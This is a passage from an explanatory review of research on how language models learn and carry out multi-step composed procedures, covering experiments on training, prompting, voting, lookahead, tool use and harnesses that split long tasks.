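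Their analysis of GPT-5.4's errors distinguishes learning a language's grammar from using it. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before the program could run. Its Whitespace programs, for example, often contained visible characters, which the language forbids. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98 it usually wrote valid code, and the most common problem was a program that did the wrong thing. GPT-5.4 often had the right general algorithm but translated it badly, for instance by ending up one cell away from the correct one.

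The models solved problems only in the easiest of four groups, so they could manage a single simple operation but not a longer combination. They failed at combining commands as much as at executing them, because the documentation explains the commands but not how to combine them. Allowing GPT-5.4 up to five attempts, with error messages after each, raised its best score to only 11.2%.

### Rules that depend on something unstated

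A model may be able to infer a rule from examples and still fail because it hasn't worked out what the rule applies to. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with words arranged on a hidden grid or line. The prompt first gives a long sequence in which each word is followed by one of its neighbours. It then gives a few examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it, and asks for the partner of a new word.

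GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both had some success when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed when the words were on a grid. When the researchers gave the coordinates of every word, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the task almost perfectly. These two models could infer the rule from the examples and apply it, so the difficulty must have come from reconstructing the grid or keeping it available.

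Both models could usually say that the words formed a grid of the right size. But the grading was lenient and didn't check whether they had put each word in the right place, and finding the word two places down requires more than a rough idea of the layout.

Stating the layout solved this problem, and ten examples of the rule were then enough. More examples alone would not necessarily have solved it. PEN may be hard to infer for a similar reason, since its input-output examples also don't state the underlying structure.

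Learning new material and applying it also seem to be partly separate abilities. *CLBench-V*, a July 2026 test that combines text with images, scores the two separately. Of the six models tested, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B was best at learning new knowledge and Qwen3.5-Plus best at applying it.

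## Can few-shot prompting replace training on the composition?

Few-shot prompting can replace training on a composition when the model already carries out the operations reliably and only has to learn how to combine them. When a model makes too many mistakes during the procedure, training on worked examples of the composition has brought large improvements, and a few hundred examples can be enough for a pretrained model. Training on the parts alone has usually not been enough. Most of this evidence comes from separate experiments, since few researchers have compared prompting and training on the same procedure with the same model.

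### How many examples does a composition need?

Thomm and colleagues measured how many examples a network needs to learn a composed task when it is trained on the sub-tasks at the same time. Their network had the architecture of Meta's LLaMA models, with 150 million weights, and started from random weights, so it had no earlier training. Every example began with a label for its task. The researchers counted a task as learned only when accuracy was nearly perfect.

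They considered four hypotheses about how many examples the whole task needs:

- H1: a small, constant number (for the composition tasks, they tested this only with prompts).
- H2: fewer than the hardest sub-task needs.
- H3: fewer than all the sub-tasks need together.
- H4: more than all the sub-tasks need together.

A network that reuses what it has learned should satisfy H2 or at least H3, because it only has to learn how the parts fit together.

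Besides PEN and PERM, the experiments used two tasks from Dziri and colleagues. One is multiplication, and the other is choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two neighbours. A simple method for the list task goes through the numbers in order and updates the best sum at each one to either the previous best sum or the new number plus the best sum from two places back, whichever is larger. For the list 3, 5, 4, the best sums are 3, 5 and 7.

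| Whole task | Sub-tasks, with the number of examples of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| PEN | Copy (20,000); copy in reverse (20,000); follow the chain (60,000); PEN with the chain written out (100,000) | 200,000 |
| PERM | Follow the chain (40,000); follow it and count (40,000); follow it and reverse (150,000) | 230,000 |
| Highest sum | Write out the best sum at every number (25,000) | 25,000 |
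| Multiplication | Multiply by one digit (10,000); add (190,000) | 200,000 |

With these amounts, the network learned nearly all the sub-tasks almost perfectly. The next table compares its accuracy on the whole tasks, in percent, with that of networks trained only on the whole task. Each figure comes from a single training run.

| Whole task | Examples of the whole | With sub-tasks | Without sub-tasks |
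|---|---|---|---|
| PEN | 100,000 | 0 | not run |
| PEN | 300,000 | not run | 0 |
| PEN | 500,000 | 93 | 74 |
| PEN | 750,000 | 95 | 98 |
| PEN | 1,000,000 | 97 | 98 |
| PERM | 150,000 | 25 | not run |
| PERM | 230,000 | 30 | not run |
| PERM | 500,000 | not run | 21 |
| PERM | 1,000,000 | 74 | 68 |
| PERM | 1,500,000 | 91 | 65 |
| PERM | 2,000,000 | 91 | 98 |
| Highest sum | 25,000 | 68 | 67 |
| Highest sum | 50,000 | 85 | 84 |
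| Highest sum | 100,000 | 95 | 95 |
| Highest sum | 200,000 | 99 | 99 |
| Multiplication | 200,000 | 65 | 56 |
| Multiplication | 400,000 | 68 | 63 |
| Multiplication | 800,000 | 74 | 78 |
| Multiplication | 1,600,000 | 77 | 77 |

H4 fits all four tasks best. The network reached only 30% on PERM when trained on as many examples as all its sub-tasks had together. It needed eight times as many examples for the highest-sum task as for its sub-task, and it never learned multiplication. Sharing weights across all layers, which had worked well on other compositional tasks, raised the PERM score to 98% with 1.5 million examples but left it at 29% with 230,000.

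Two details weaken the case a little. Thomm and colleagues describe a million PEN examples as roughly ten times the total for the sub-tasks, but the factor is five if the total includes the sub-task that writes out the chain. They also trained no network with sub-tasks on between 100,000 and 500,000 PEN examples, so they didn't test the total of 200,000 directly. This gap probably doesn't matter, since even 500,000 examples gave only 93%.

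The multiplication test has a larger problem. Long multiplication requires shifting each partial product to the left before adding, and none of the sub-tasks included this step. The network therefore had to learn a new operation as well as a new combination.

### Did practice on the parts help?

Thomm and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that the network gained no significant benefit from the sub-tasks and probably learned each composition from scratch. With 500,000 examples of PEN, accuracy was 93% with the sub-tasks and 74% without them. With 1.5 million examples of PERM, it was 91% with them and 65% without.

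These differences could be due to chance, since each is between two single runs. Without sub-tasks, accuracy on PERM fell from 68% to 65% when the network got half a million more examples, so results vary from run to run. Across the 14 amounts of data tested both with and without sub-tasks, the network did better with sub-tasks in seven cases, worse in four and equally well in three. The clearest gains from sub-tasks came at the smaller or middle amounts, and there was no advantage at the largest.

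Practice on the parts may therefore help when examples of the whole are scarce, but testing this would take several runs at each size. Even if it does help, the network still needed hundreds of thousands of examples of PEN, so any reuse of the parts was inefficient.

Writing out the intermediate steps made a much clearer difference. One of PEN's sub-tasks is effectively PEN with a chain of thought, because the network writes each word of the chain along with its neighbour. With 100,000 examples, the network reached 91% to 99% on this sub-task, but 0% on ordinary PEN with the same number of examples. Similarly, it learned to write out every best sum from 25,000 examples, but needed 200,000 to give only the final one.

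A network can also learn the intermediate steps without writing them out. The researchers trained a smaller network, with 28 million weights, to predict two intermediate words at layers partway through: the answer word it had reached and the chain word to the left of that answer word. It reached 98% on PEN with 300,000 examples, while the larger network had scored 0% with the same number. The main experiments show that learning a composition from inputs and final answers is inefficient, but they provide much less evidence about learning from worked examples.

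### Learning the parts from the whole

Thomm and colleagues also tested whether a network that knows the whole task learns the parts more easily. They took a network that had learned PEN without any sub-tasks and trained it to write out the chain. It reached 92% with 8,000 examples and 99% with 50,000, compared with the 100,000 they had used before. A network that had learned PERM reached 80% on following the chain after 1,000 examples and 99% after 20,000.

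Learning the composed task had apparently taught the networks something very like its parts. The researchers suggest that the final solution may be compositional even though the network didn't learn it by combining parts. They also point out that 50,000 examples is still far more than the handful an ideal learner would need.

### Why one example was enough for a search program

The search program that found the PEN procedure from a single solved problem fills in a table. Each entry holds one of eight actions, such as moving left, moving right, matching, writing the current word or stopping. The results of the last two actions determine which entry to use next. There are 11 possible results, so the table has 11 × 11 = 121 entries and can be filled in 8¹²¹, or about 10¹⁰⁹, ways.

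The program changes table entries one at a time, keeps changes that get more of the answer right, and starts again when it gets stuck, rather than trying every table. A working table only has to produce a short loop: return to the last word written, move left, match, move right, write. The loop stops if the match fails.

Thomm and colleagues say the LLaMA network needed a million times as many examples as the program. But the program started with the operations, while the network had to learn from strings of characters what a word, a neighbour and a match are. The comparison shows that the right way to combine the operations is easy to find once they exist as separate pieces that a program can call. The network had practised the same operations, but ordinary training does not turn them into separate pieces.

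### A theorem on sample inefficiency

Thomm and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem. It states that there are families of tasks on which a network trained by gradient descent needs vastly more examples than an optimal learner, by a factor that can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. (Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.)

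In the proof, the single training example is a logical formula satisfied by exactly one assignment of true and false values, and its label only confirms that a solution exists. The learner is then tested on the value of each variable in that solution. With enough time, a learner can find the solution by brute force, store it, and answer every question. A fast learner that passed the test would be a fast method for solving such formulas, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

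The argument then connects computing time to data. Suppose that solving a puzzle of size n takes K(n) units of computation and that the trained network uses z(n) units to answer one question. Thomm and colleagues assume that a network memorises its examples after a fixed number of passes and learns nothing useful afterwards. Its total training time is then proportional to the number of examples times z(n), so it can only do enough computation to solve the puzzle if it gets at least about

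K(n) / z(n)

examples. For a puzzle that takes exponential time to solve, this number is enormous. The extra examples also mustn't give the solution away, so the theorem requires that whatever generates them is too fast to have solved the puzzle itself.

The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but it gives little information about ordinary procedures, because its tasks are hard only by virtue of a difficult puzzle whose solution is hidden in them. Thomm and colleagues also prove a version in which training and test examples come from the same distribution, but it relies on breaking RSA encryption. PEN has no such hidden puzzle. A chain of three steps, each using one of its three operations, has only 27 possibilities, and simple hill climbing found the procedure.

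They argue that the search becomes hard when a model has many operations to choose from, as a general-purpose language model does. This is true when the model learns from final answers, but worked examples remove most of the difficulty by showing each step separately. The theorem also does not rule out a learner that does the hard computation when it answers a question, and reasoning models do at least some of their work then.

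### Training a pretrained model on worked steps

A pretrained model starts with far more useful knowledge than a random network. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen3-4B on Atom-Task, in which a model applies a series of operations to a sequence of Greek letters. The five operations are reversing the sequence, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling every letter, removing repeated neighbours, and moving the first letter to the end. A worked example records the remaining operations as well as the current sequence:

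| Operation | Before | After | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | αβγ | ααββγγ | Reverse, swap pairs |
| Reverse | ααββγγ | γγββαα | Swap pairs |
| Swap pairs | γγββαα | δδααββ | Nothing |

They compared three training sets: 5,000 single steps, 1,666 three-step examples, and a mix of 833 three-step and 500 five-step examples. Each set contains about 5,000 steps, so all three provide roughly equal practice on the operations. The five-step examples used at most two different operations each. The table gives percent accuracy on 500 new problems of each length, averaged over three training runs.

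| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step examples | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three- and five-step examples | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three-step examples, final answers only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

Training on short compositions clearly helped with longer ones. The model trained only on single steps could chain three of them fairly well, but its accuracy per step seems to have fallen as the chains got longer. If errors were independent, its 91.8% accuracy on three steps would imply about 97% per step, and its 22.3% on nine steps only about 85%. Doubling may be part of the reason, because it produces sequences longer than most of those in the training data.

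The model needed relatively few three-step examples. Trained on a tenth of the three-step set, or about 167 examples, it scored 91.9% on three steps, 78.0% on five and 58.7% on seven. These scores matched or beat those from training on 5,000 single-step examples, which contain about ten times as many steps in total.

The model could also use an operation in a chain after seeing it only on its own. Liang and colleagues used 4,000 single-step examples and 1,000 longer ones that omitted one operation. Accuracy on nine-step problems was between 66.7% and 87.1%, depending on which operation was left out. If the test problems used the five operations equally often, about 87% of the nine-step ones contained the missing operation, so the model must have combined it with others correctly in many of them.

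Accuracy fell more on longer chains when the worked steps no longer included the full list of remaining operations and the current input. In this test, average accuracy dropped from 96.9% to 95.6% on three steps and from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven. This agrees with the evidence that losing track of the state becomes a bigger source of error in longer procedures.

Examples in the prompt still helped after training. With no examples in the prompt, the model trained on three-step examples scored 82.5% on seven steps. It scored 88.9% with one example, 90.9% with two and 89.9% with three. The one-example figures match those in the main results, so the main tests apparently used one example. The experiments compare trained models only with one another, so they show that training can teach this composition but not how well an untrained Qwen3-4B would do with the same examples in its prompt.

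Like Yang, Li and Wipf, Liang and colleagues bound the error on the whole task by a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps. In Liang and colleagues' version, the same predictor carries out every step, and the constant doesn't grow with the number of steps, T. The error from limited data grows in proportion to √(T/n), where n is the number of training examples per step. Making the procedure four times as long only doubles this error, because training on any step improves the same predictor. But the sum of the step errors can grow with every step, and the guarantee weakens when the states differ from those in training, as with unusually long sequences.

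Training on solutions doesn't always work this well. It barely helped on Guo and colleagues' list-reordering puzzles, which require finding the right swaps, and a finished solution doesn't show how to find them. In Atom-Task, by contrast, the problem states every operation.

### Rewarding the model for correct compositions

Training doesn't have to show the model any worked compositions. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which only requires checking final answers. They gave 25 string functions meaningless names. For example, "func_16" removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tiheess" becomes "tihes".

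The experiment had two stages. In the first, the researchers showed Llama 3.1 8B the definition of one function at a time, collected its correct solutions, and trained it on them with the definitions removed. The model then had to apply a function such as func_16 from its name alone. In the second stage, it trained on either single functions or nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), still without definitions, making 16 attempts at each problem. The test used functions that the model had never combined in this stage.

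The researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs, training the model to imitate its own correct solutions.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90% but barely improved it on longer chains. Training on pairs generalized to chains of three functions and, with about 15% accuracy, to chains of four.

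Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning does more than make a model more likely to give answers it could already produce occasionally. On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead over the original grew from 4 points with one attempt per problem to about 25 points with about 1,000 attempts. If training had only made existing answers more likely, the lead should have shrunk, as it did on one and two functions.

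The models also made different kinds of mistakes on three-function problems. Those without reinforcement learning on pairs mostly ignored some of the functions or misread how they were nested. The model trained this way never ignored the composition, and most of its failures were mistakes in carrying out a single function. It had learned to compose, but it still solved only about 28% of the problems.

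Practice on pairs also helped with another task, Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned Countdown's basic operations solved 17% of the three-number problems. After reinforcement learning on single and paired string functions, it solved 35%, without reinforcement learning on Countdown itself. A model that had never learned Countdown's operations failed completely.

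The tests don't give the model the definitions, so they don't measure how well it would compose functions defined in its prompt. That task is easier in one respect, because the model can look up the definitions.

### Does the training data have to contain compositions?

Several other studies found that training on separate skills is a poor substitute for training on their combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that mastered two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning almost always failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on the individual skills may not be enough for the composed tasks. Thomm and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry, in which networks that knew a composed task quickly learned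 its parts.

Training on compositions of two problems is often enough to improve performance on longer compositions. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became a value in the second. Adding these pairs to reinforcement learning raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

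The shape of the composition matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked models learning Countdown through reinforcement learning in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* The models generalized to problems with more numbers and to structures not seen in training. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak on expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

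Researchers disagree about which kind of training teaches composition. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts when the earlier supervised training had included two-part problems. Without them, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions. A model that first trained on solved compositions reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%.

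These results seem to conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to compose through reinforcement learning alone. Where the training began may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, and discarded any problem on which all 16 attempts failed, because then there is no success to reinforce. The other two studies applied reinforcement learning directly to longer chains, where a model without practice in composing would hardly ever succeed.

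Ma and Anand (2026) go further in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* and argue that supervised training supplies all the compositional ability. In their program-writing experiments, reinforcement learning maintained this ability but did not extend it to deeper compositions. A handful of examples was enough if none had a shortcut, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. In the toy procedure, a palindrome such as "kayak" would be an example with a shortcut.

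The failure of rejection fine-tuning also doesn't show that supervised training can't teach composition. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on its own solutions, but it had produced few good ones to train on. Liang and colleagues supplied correct steps in a fixed format, and supervised training worked very well. The quality of the examples probably matters more than the choice between the two methods.

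### The same information in a prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model. The information was about invented things, so the model couldn't already know it. For example, one statement was "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model was tested on whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.

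Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning. On a set of descriptions of fictional celebrities, the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong when it had to give the name for a description after training only on examples that put the name first. The model was nearly perfect when the whole set was in its prompt. Prompting also did much better on simple logical inferences, such as concluding from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. On a larger body of invented facts about 110 categories, prompting's advantage was smaller, and it nearly disappeared when the model had only one fact about a category.

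In a preliminary experiment, the researchers invented a procedure called "derivatoids", which transforms expressions by rules similar to those for derivatives in calculus. The model saw some combinations of rules and had to apply others. Prompting again beat fine-tuning, especially with few examples. This is the closest available comparison for composed procedures, but the procedure was simple, and the experiment doesn't show which method would work better over dozens of steps.

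Fine-tuning improved greatly when the training data stated more of what followed from the original information. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read that information in a prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning then matched or beat prompting in many of the tests.

These results are consistent with the success of training on Atom-Task. Lampinen and colleagues mostly trained on statements and tested conclusions that the statements didn't spell out, whereas Liang and colleagues trained on the steps and tested more of the same steps. Fine-tuning seems to be good at making a model repeat a practised operation reliably, but worse at letting it use a fact in a new way.

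### When is training worth the cost?

Prompting is the better choice when the information changes often, when the model has to use it flexibly, or when only a few examples exist. A rule in a prompt can be changed by editing a sentence. With a description in the prompt, o1-preview solved most PEN problems, while the small LLaMA network needed hundreds of thousands of examples to do as well. But o1-preview had already been trained extensively in reasoning, so its success didn't come from the prompt alone.

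With prompting, the model has to process the description and examples again for every new conversation. A prompt can hold only a limited amount of material, and adding more can make the model less accurate. Lampinen and colleagues kept only an eighth of the documents in the prompt for their largest datasets, partly because longer prompts caused interference.

Training is more attractive when a model will carry out the same long procedure many times and prompting leaves too many errors. Modest hardware can be enough, as when Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a single consumer graphics card by adjusting a small set of added weights. Reinforcement learning takes much more computation. Yuan and colleagues' model, for example, made 16 attempts at each problem, and their training sets had 50,000 problems. Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities, which is why Lampinen and colleagues mixed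 ordinary question-answering examples into some of their training data.

Training a model on an exactly defined procedure also requires producing thousands of correct worked examples or checking thousands of answers, which in practice takes a program that carries out the procedure. Once that program exists, training a model to imitate it makes sense mainly for research, or when the model has to use the same skill on problems the program can't handle.

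## Can splitting the work or running code remove the errors?

Splitting the work or running code can remove most execution errors, even from very long procedures. In 2025, one system made more than a million moves in the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake by using separate model calls for each move. But splitting doesn't fix a step that the model usually gets wrong, and code can't carry out steps that depend on what a text means. In most of the successes, people or a stronger model worked out how to divide the task.

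### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that wrote out the whole solution began to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves.

In MAKER, each call to the model produces a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. No prompt includes the full history of moves, so the millionth prompt is about as long as the first.

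The system asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers are identical. The right answer then wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves. At that rate, only about a third of attempts at this puzzle would be error-free. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of an error-free solution, according to the paper's formulas.

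| Accuracy of a single answer | Lead needed | Average answers per move |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. At 99.9% accuracy, a 30-disk puzzle, which takes more than a billion moves, would need a lead of four instead of three.

Voting is much less efficient when each call covers many moves, because two 1,000-move answers agree only if every move matches. At 99% accuracy per move, completing the task with 1,000-move calls would, by the formulas, cost roughly 17,000 times as much as with single-move calls.

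Meyerson and colleagues first estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of moves. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, over o3-mini, which made fewer mistakes but would have cost more overall. The error rate per move stayed about the same when the puzzle had more disks, so individual moves don't get harder in larger puzzles.

MAKER also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Few answers were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average accuracy. It mainly helped by reducing the number of moves whose first two answers were both wrong. Voting works best when repeated answers don't share the same mistakes. A few moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one of them took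 18 rounds of voting.

The system solved the whole puzzle without an error. With at least three answers per move, this took more than three million calls, while a short program can list the same moves almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used the puzzle to test reliability over many steps.

### Steps that voting can't fix

MAKER both shortened the context and separated the steps, so its success doesn't show which helped more. *LEAD*, from March 2026, compared the two on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with a strategy in the prompt. In one condition, the model made as many moves as it could, then started again from the current position with a fresh prompt. This limits the context but still allows many moves per response. In the other condition, each call covered one move, which generally worked better, so separating the steps has a benefit beyond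 shortening the context.

GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger Checker Jumping puzzles, where it did better with restarts than with one move per call. Once it got the first move of a response right, it tended to get the later moves right too. With restarts, it could begin a response at an easy position and continue through a hard one, whereas with one move per call it had to begin a new response at every hard position.

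These hard positions limit MAKER's method. In Checker Jumping, the models got most moves right nearly every time, but on larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. They usually chose a correct move and then wrote out the new board incorrectly. For example, o4-mini left a red checker out of a long row of red ones, while GPT-5.2 added an extra blue one. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes the position easier to copy, and o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks.

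Requiring more votes makes an error more likely when the wrong answer is more probable than the right one. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has 60%, the right one wins 23% of the time when winning takes a lead of three votes, but only 2% when it takes a lead of ten. If the wrong answer wins, the next call receives the wrong board and has no earlier board to check it against. The researchers call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

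Their solution is to let the model look ahead when it is unsure:

1. The model predicts the next move and board several times. If all the predictions agree, the system accepts them.
2. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves in a row, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The system rejects any sequence that contradicts the move already made, and the remaining sequences vote on the next move.

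Starting one move earlier helps for the same reason that restarts helped GPT-5.2. On its hardest move with 15 checkers per side, 50% of predictions were right when they started at that move, 74% when they started one move earlier, and 100% when they started two moves earlier.

The table gives the percentage of Checker Jumping puzzles solved, with 50 attempts at each size.

| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Lookahead |
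|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 failed every puzzle with 15 checkers per side but solved 96% of those with 16. The larger puzzles take more moves, so the number of moves can't explain the failures. They could all come from a single position that the model usually gets wrong.

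Lookahead uses many more tokens than voting. For 13 checkers per side, o4-mini used about 0.5 million tokens with one answer per move, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with lookahead. GPT-5.2 used about 43.5 million tokens on the 323-move puzzle, partly because the researchers required 70 matching answers instead of 17 before skipping the lookahead. They set the higher threshold because the model's first answers often agreed on a wrong board.

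Other solutions may take less work. Different models struggled with largely different positions, so a vote among several models might avoid many of the errors. Numbering the checkers might make the board easier to copy. The researchers suggest both ideas but didn't test them.

### Handing the steps to a program

Running an ordinary program avoids copying errors such as losing a checker from a row. Guo and colleagues measured how much a program helps on their list-reordering puzzles. The models could call a ready-made solver, which finds the shortest sequence of swaps by exhaustive search, and then had to report the solution. On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, the twelve models solved 76% to 94% with the solver and 17% to 42% by reasoning alone. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent.

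| Swaps needed | Reasoning alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87.5 | 94.2 |
| 11–20 | 64.5 | 93.8 |
| 21–30 | 43.0 | 92.1 |
| 31–40 | 25.8 | 89.4 |
| 41–50 | 13.9 | 86.7 |
| More than 50 | 6.6 | 82.3 |

Changing the prompt helped much less. On the puzzles with more than 20 swaps, encouraging the models to reason for longer raised accuracy by about one point, and telling them the exact number of swaps raised it by four to seven. GPT-4o also wrote fewer tokens with the solver, averaging 312 per puzzle compared with 1,847 without it.

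Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to mistakes in formatting, reading or copying between the model and the solver. Accuracy still fell slightly, probably because longer solutions leave more to copy. The prompt also told the models to verify and explain every step, which gave them another chance to introduce errors.

The solver did both the planning and the execution, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from exact execution. The solver also never made a mistake. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the benefit of tools.

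A model that has to write its own program can get the program wrong, as GPT-4 usually did on PEN. This is less of a problem for newer models, and the best of them solved every Python problem in Sharma and Chopra's tests. But code doesn't help when a model has failed to infer the procedure from the examples, because the model can't then write the right program.

Some procedures can't be fully written as programs, because a program needs an exact rule for every step. Multiplication, PEN and the Tower of Hanoi have such rules, but writing a summary or holding a conversation does not. Many everyday procedures mix the two kinds of step. To count the complaints in a set of customer letters, a program can go through the letters and keep an exact count, but something else has to judge whether each letter is a complaint.

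### A program around the model

In these mixed procedures, a program can do the counting and call a model for the judgements. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies this arrangement. A harness is the software around a model that controls the model's input and which tools it can use. The paper's main example is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), a harness that stores a long text in a Python session instead of putting it in the prompt. The model writes code to inspect the text or cut it up, and the code can send pieces to fresh copies of the model. The main model receives only what the code prints, up to 20,000 characters at a time.

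To count complaints, the model could write a program that divides the letters into batches, has a fresh copy of the model label each batch, and adds up the labels. With ten times as many letters, the program would make more calls to the model, but each call would look much the same. Zhang and colleagues describe such calls as "locally in-distribution", meaning that each has a familiar kind of input even if the whole task is new.

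One experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on short versions of six tasks, with and without a harness, and then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The bare model, which reads the whole text in its prompt, often scored higher on the short versions than the model with the harness (the RLM), but it improved less on the long ones. The RLM's scores on the long versions closely followed its scores in training.

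The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bare model, because the longest test had 2 to 4 million tokens and the researchers had to artificially extend the model's normal limit of 262,144. But they report the same pattern on tasks that fit within the normal limit, including one that grew only from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

They also tested a harness that could run code but not call other copies of the model. It did well when a program could solve the whole task, such as following links through a large graph. It struggled on OOLONG, where the model has to label many short texts and answer questions about the totals. The RLM did better there because it could delegate the labelling to copies of the model, which were about as accurate in the long tests as in the short ones.

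Even in a long OOLONG input, though, the label for one text doesn't depend on the label for another, so a mistake changes the total slightly without affecting later labels. In PEN, one wrong match usually ruins everything after it. The OOLONG results therefore show that a model can repeat a step many times, but not that it can carry a value through a long chain of dependent steps.

### Finding the decomposition

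MAKER, lookahead and the RLM all keep each call short and familiar, but a person or model must first find a suitable way to divide the task. In the puzzle experiments, people supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a preliminary system in which models divided the task of multiplying large numbers. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. They call the results promising but leave open whether some important tasks can't be divided this way.

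In Zhang and colleagues' length tests, the model learned through reinforcement learning how to split a task and reused that split on longer versions of the same task. They then tried eight harder benchmarks, most with very long texts, that couldn't obviously be split in the same way as the training tasks. The table gives average scores.

| Setting | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 22.6 | 30.5 |
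| RLM without further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM after reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM after reinforcement learning on artificial tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM after training on solved artificial tasks | not run | 58.5 |

The harness alone made the weaker model worse, so being able to split up a task helps only a model that splits it well. The harness greatly improved the stronger model, but reinforcement learning on the short tasks added only 2.4 points.

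A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, created the artificial tasks in the last two rows. For each benchmark, the researchers gave Opus separate example problems and some of Qwen's earlier attempts. Opus worked out a strategy for dividing the problems, then built new tasks that the strategy would solve. For the last row, Qwen3.8-27B trained on thousands of solutions that followed these strategies. After training, it called copies of itself in 97% of its attempts, up from 43%. Qwen had learned to apply strategies that Opus found with knowledge of the kinds of problems in the test.

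Zhang and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to a composed procedure. The model had to solve four problems in a row, and each correct answer unlocked the next problem. The problems came from a set of 87 that the trained Qwen model solved 97.5% of the time when it saw them separately. If its errors were independent, it should solve all four about 90% of the time. The expected rate could be somewhat lower, because the researchers had picked problems that this model did well on, or higher, because it had two attempts at each problem. When the model worked through the problems in a single run, it solved all four only 55.2% of the time.

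When the researchers then suggested in the prompt that the model solve one problem and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself, its success rate fell to 47.2%. Training it on examples of handing over the work raised the rate to 77.5%. The original Qwen3.8-27B solved the separate problems only 57.7% of the time, and the same training lowered its success rate on all four from 19.3% to 9.9%.
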